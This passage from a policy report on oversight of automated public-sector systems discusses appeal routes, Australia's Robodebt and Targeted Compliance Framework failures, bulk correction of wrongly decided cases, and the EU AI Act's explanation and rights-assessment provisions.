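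Operators may cite security to hide an embarrassing failure, so someone outside the operator, such as the regulator, should approve what the operator withholds. The auditor should always see the full record. Most withheld entries should have a review date, because the need for secrecy can end. For instance, a sensor fault no longer needs to be secret once staff have replaced the sensor.

A yearly summary carries little security risk. It should include the number of changes proposed, refused, rolled back and made as emergencies, the defects that auditors found, and whether those defects were fixed. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) provides a public dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations, and an operator could track its auditors' findings in the same way.

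The operator can also publish the latest fingerprint of its log every day. If the operator later rewrote the log, anyone who had saved the fingerprint could help prove it. If each entry includes a long random number, nobody can work out the contents from the fingerprint.

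## Appeals and redress

Publishing a change lets people object to it, but their options depend on whether an official has made a decision about them individually. A claimant whose benefit stops can contest the decision in their own case. When a change to traffic signals leaves pedestrians too little time to cross, it affects everyone who uses the junction, and none of them has an individual decision to contest.

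### Four kinds of challenge

The table shows the usual routes in England. Other countries have similar routes but different time limits. The supplier's ten days are a suggestion.

| Challenge | Where it goes | Time limit | Can anyone suspend the change? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person contests an individual outcome, such as the loss of a benefit | The agency reconsiders, then a tribunal hears an appeal | Usually one month for each step | The tribunal can replace that person's decision, but the rule still applies to everyone else | A new decision and the money owed |
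| A group contests a change to a shared system, such as new green times | The council or operator, then the High Court | For the court, promptly and within three months at most | The court can, before the full hearing | An order that cancels the change or makes the council decide again |
| An operator contests a ministerial direction | The minister, then the High Court | The same | The court can, but may be reluctant if the minister cites national security | An order that cancels the direction |
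| A supplier contests the refusal of a change | An independent expert named in the contract, then the courts | Ten working days to ask for the expert | No, the refusal stands during the dispute | A fresh review, or costs if the contract allows them |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that in Australia a tribunal makes a fresh decision on all the evidence, including evidence the agency never had. In judicial review, a court normally considers only whether the agency's decision was lawful, and sends the matter back to the agency if it was not.

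In Britain, claimants generally cannot appeal to the tribunal against a decision that only suspends a benefit, so someone whose benefit was suspended under the example rule would have to complain or go to the High Court. An agency that adopts such a rule should offer its own review by a caseworker within two working days, and keep paying the benefit until the caseworker decides.

Three months is far too long for an operator whose minister has ordered something dangerous for that night. The operator's objection should go to the safety regulator the same day. For suppliers, the main danger is that an engineer approves a change under threat of a claim, so the contract should state that refusing a change in good faith on safety grounds is not a breach.

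### How Robodebt miscalculated debts

Individual appeals failed to stop an unlawful rule in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which tried to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015, went online in September 2016 and ended in June 2020. Software applied fixed rules in both Robodebt and the later cancellations described below, and modern AI caused neither. Software would apply the example benefits rule in the same way once an AI system had drafted it.

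Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Robodebt instead took the income employers had reported to the tax office for a longer period and spread it evenly across the fortnights. In a speech on tribunal reform, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the judge Kyrou (2024) explains that the law allowed such averaging only as a last resort in very rare circumstances.

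An invented case shows the error. A student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefit for the next 13. Averaging gives the student an income of A$500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the software calculates an overpayment of:

13 × (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$2,275

The scheme also added a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring the debt to A$2,502.50. The student owes nothing.

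Before Robodebt, a compliance officer reviewed the cases with the largest discrepancies and often asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves, and anyone who did not reply could receive a debt. The department's lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law.

According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the Robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts. A statement by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

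### Why successful appeals did not stop it

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 first-level decisions and accepted it in about 114. Shorten, the minister who later dealt with the royal commission's findings, gave a figure of 424 adverse decisions in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. On either count, the department lost roughly four times in five when the tribunal considered the legality of averaging.

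Each ruling settled one person's debt. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions, so later applicants could not cite them. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Professor Terry Carney, held that averaging could not prove a debt in law. He had asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not address two of the questions.

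The department then decided it had no grounds to challenge his ruling, but continued to use averaging. An appeal to the tribunal's second level would usually have produced a published decision. Kyrou reports that an internal recommendation in May 2018 was not to challenge another ruling, because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

The rulings also did not reach the people who could have ended the scheme. The royal commission found that nobody ever told the head of the department about them. The New Daily reports that the manager of the appeals branch admitted she had not read a key ruling. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. The staff had other work, but about 33 decisions per person per year does not sound impossible, and they could have started with the cases the department lost.

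The department stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, about 32 months after Carney's ruling. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The class action and the publicity around it brought about changes that hundreds of private victories had not.

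Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new one must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law and report systemic problems to ministers and agencies. It can also compel an agency to attend. Its president can send an important case to a senior panel, and most other tribunal members must take the panel's decision into account in similar cases. Kyrou is confident that these measures together would prevent another Robodebt.

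They remove the secrecy, but an agency can still resist a public ruling. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the social services department was recalculating a different group of debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that in October the department announced it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead. The new panel may carry more weight, but an operator's procedures should not depend on a tribunal forcing it to act.

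### When the law changed and the software did not

The second Australian case involved far fewer people, but it came after Robodebt and exposed a gap in change control. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other requirements. Deloitte reviewed its computer system in the report with the false references.

Until April 2022, the law said officials "must" reduce or cancel a persistent offender's payment if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", which required an official to consider whether cancellation was the right response, but the software stayed the same. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how an official decided whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse and recorded the answer. If the answer was no, the system cancelled the payment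 immediately, without anyone considering whether cancellation was the right response.

A person took part in every case, but the software gave that person no way to make the decision the law required. The approvals, fingerprints and tests described in earlier sections would not have caught this either, because they begin only when someone requests a change to the system, and nobody did. A change in the law should therefore open a change request automatically, even if the software turns out not to need changing.

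Services Australia, which runs the payments, nearly caught the mistake when it asked the employment department what removing "must" would do. The department replied that it did not intend to change any processes. Its policy team assumed that the lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording. Staff missed the fault in later quality checks because they believed the automated step was lawful.

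Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. By then the agencies had made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). If the cancellations were spread evenly, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning.

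Each person lost at least four weeks of income and had to reapply. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but an average of 16% of the people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. Many of these people would struggle to appeal, and the standard cancellation letter mentioned the right to do so in small print at the end.

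### Correcting every case

Suppose that over a year the example benefits rule applies to 12,000 people, and 360 of them lose money they should have received. Most of the others lose nothing because they explain the mismatched address before their next payment is due. If one in ten of the 360 appeals, and all of them win, the agency corrects 36 cases:

360 − 36 = 324 people still without their money

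If 12 officers share the 36 appeals, each sees three in a year and may not notice a pattern. Appeals are also slow, with the median tribunal case against Services Australia taking 16 weeks in 2023–24, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. If the first appeal took that long, about 110 more people would lose money before it succeeded (360 ÷ 52 × 16).

If the agency loses even one appeal because of the rule rather than the claimant's particular facts, someone outside the team should check within five working days whether the same fault could affect others. If it could, the agency corrects all the cases itself, in five steps.

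**The accountable official suspends the rule within one working day** and returns to the old procedure, in which a caseworker writes first. Anyone whose payment is stopped gets it back the same day. The official needs a credible reason to think the rule is wrong, but not a final legal opinion. Suspending a sound rule for a month means some overpayments, but someone could lose their home if a faulty rule stays in place. The Ombudsman concluded that the employment department had passed this risk to jobseekers by waiting. Staff must also check that the live system has stopped, because another 45 jobseekers in Australia received automated cancellations after the decision to pause.

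**Find everyone affected.** The release log shows when the rule went live, so the agency can list all 12,000 people it applied to. The list must include those who have stopped claiming, those who have died and those who appealed and lost. To find the 360 among them, two teams could search separately by different methods. If one finds 300 people, the other finds 240, and 200 are on both lists, the estimated total is:

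300 × 240 ÷ 200 = 360

The teams have found 340 different people between them, so about 20 are probably still missing. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If both teams overlook people with incomplete files, the true number missing will be higher.

Software can recalculate what the law allowed each person and compare it with what they received, while caseworkers check the doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest. Reading 12,000 files at 20 minutes each would take 4,000 hours. The correction is also a change to a live system, so it needs its own tier and tests. Fixes for two earlier faults in the Australian system created a third, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

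Each letter should give the date of the mistake, the amount owed, how the agency calculated it and how to dispute it. The Ombudsman criticised Australian letters that left out when the cancellation had happened or how much the person would receive. Post is a poor way to reach these claimants, because the rule selected them for having doubtful addresses, so the agency should write to both addresses and also phone or text.

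The agency pays what it owes into the claimant's usual account without asking for a claim form. Its letter to the claimant can also invite claims for further losses, such as bank charges or loan interest.

Australia's employment department took a narrower approach, reviewing each case and compensating only people who would have kept their payment if an official had applied the law properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation 651 times, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. Anyone with further losses had to make a separate claim.

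The department argued that its compensation scheme required it to consider each person's actual loss. This argument has some merit, since a lawful decision might have cancelled some of the payments anyway. But no official made that judgement at the time, and no one can reliably reconstruct it up to three years later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found it unfair to make people search for old evidence after the agencies' error, so the agency should pay where the records are unclear.

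The response to the department's letters also suggests that few people contest a decision even when invited to. If each recommendation covered one person, only 54 of the 313 people refused at first, about one in six, sent more information.

In its first report, the Ombudsman told both agencies to plan for large-scale remedies as well as case-by-case ones. DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted all of the Ombudsman's recommendations. An agency should also tell its ombudsman as soon as it suspends a rule, which DEWR took more than four months to do.

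### Remedies in American and Canadian rules

US memorandum M-25-21 includes appeals among its minimum practices for high-impact AI. People affected by an AI-enabled decision should have timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency can use its existing appeals process for this. The agency's chief AI officer can waive the practice, so a claimant's lawyer should check whether that has happened.

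Canada's directive requires a department to give clients a meaningful explanation of how and why it made a decision and to tell them about any available recourse, but it does not create a new right of appeal. Canadian claimants get more help in understanding a decision, while the American memorandum places more emphasis on having a person review it.

Neither sets out a procedure like the five steps above, so under both, the 324 people who do not appeal depend on the agency to act on its own initiative. In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended two protections that would help people before an appeal ends. Agencies should let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms, and they should not pursue a disputed debt unless the law expressly allows it.

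### Infrastructure and the EU's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the person must be subject to a decision that:

- an organisation took on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output
- has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree
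- harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, in the person's own view.

The organisation must then explain clearly what part the AI system played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides it. According to an academic commentary from AlgoSoc, this means that data-protection law takes precedence where it gives a right to an explanation.

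Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that Article 86 of the Act excludes high-risk safety components in critical infrastructure. Article 27 has the same exclusion, according to the European Commission's *Article 27*. Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services, among others, to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* reproduces the list).

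Residents get neither an explanation nor an assessment for the green times, however the AI system that calculates them is classified. If the system is a safety component, it is high-risk but excluded from both articles. If it is not a safety component, it is not high-risk under this heading, so neither article applies. The benefits rule belongs to a category that both articles cover, but a claimant may still have no right to an explanation, because the AI only drafted the rule.

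There is a reasonable case for the exclusions. Most infrastructure systems control equipment and do not make decisions about named people, so there is often no individual decision to explain. Detailed explanations could also help attackers, and safety regulators already supervise water and power.

The argument about individuals is fairly convincing for Article 86, but it has exceptions. Suppose an AI system protects an overloaded grid by choosing which streets lose power. Someone who relies on a home dialysis machine has a strong interest in knowing why it chose their street. Security does not require a complete exclusion, because the article only entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, and other laws can already restrict that right.

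The case is much weaker for Article 27. An operator can write a rights assessment without giving technical details to the public, and an assessment made in advance is most useful where nobody will receive an individual decision to appeal. It would prompt a traffic team to consider people who walk slowly, and a water company to consider people whose kidneys or medical equipment depend on the supply. A safety regulator might not ask who bears the risk. Councils and water companies should carry out such assessments voluntarily.

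Anyone with grounds to think that an organisation has broken the AI Act can still complain to the national authority that enforces it, according to Steptoe. A water or energy regulator can investigate a dangerous setting whether or not AI proposed it, and often has the power to order a correction. People can also ask a court to review a public body's decision. But complainants first need to know about the change, and without Articles 27 and 86 they depend on what the operator publishes.

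### How residents could challenge the green times

Residents will not receive a letter when a council changes its traffic lights, so the council should accept objections from groups. It could require the official responsible for the lights to answer within ten working days any objection from 25 residents, or from one organisation that represents disabled or older people.

The objection will be strongest if it concerns a limit the council has already set. Residents can time the crossing with a phone. If the published minimum is 17.5 seconds and they repeatedly measure 12, the council is breaking its own rule. It should restore the old plan the same day, before it investigates, since this causes little more than some extra queuing.

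Residents who think the minimum itself is too short need to persuade the councillors who set it, because the signals are working as the council intended. The same is true if the new plan sends commuters down a residential street and the council has accepted that in order to speed up the main road.

If the council rejects the objection, residents in England can complain to the local government ombudsman, normally within 12 months. Complaining is free, and the ombudsman can recommend a remedy but cannot force the council to accept it. Residents can also apply for judicial review. A court could cancel the plan if it found that the council had ignored its own policy or failed to consider disabled people, as equality law requires, but it would not decide how many seconds people need to cross. Anyone injured at the crossing would have to bring a separate claim for compensation.

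A crossing time cut by a few seconds is easy to overlook, so the three-month limit for judicial review may pass before anyone connects a near miss with the new timings. The council should therefore post a notice online and at each of the 40 junctions on the day the plan takes effect, with the old and new crossing times and instructions for objecting. It should also consider late objections itself for as long as the plan is in use.
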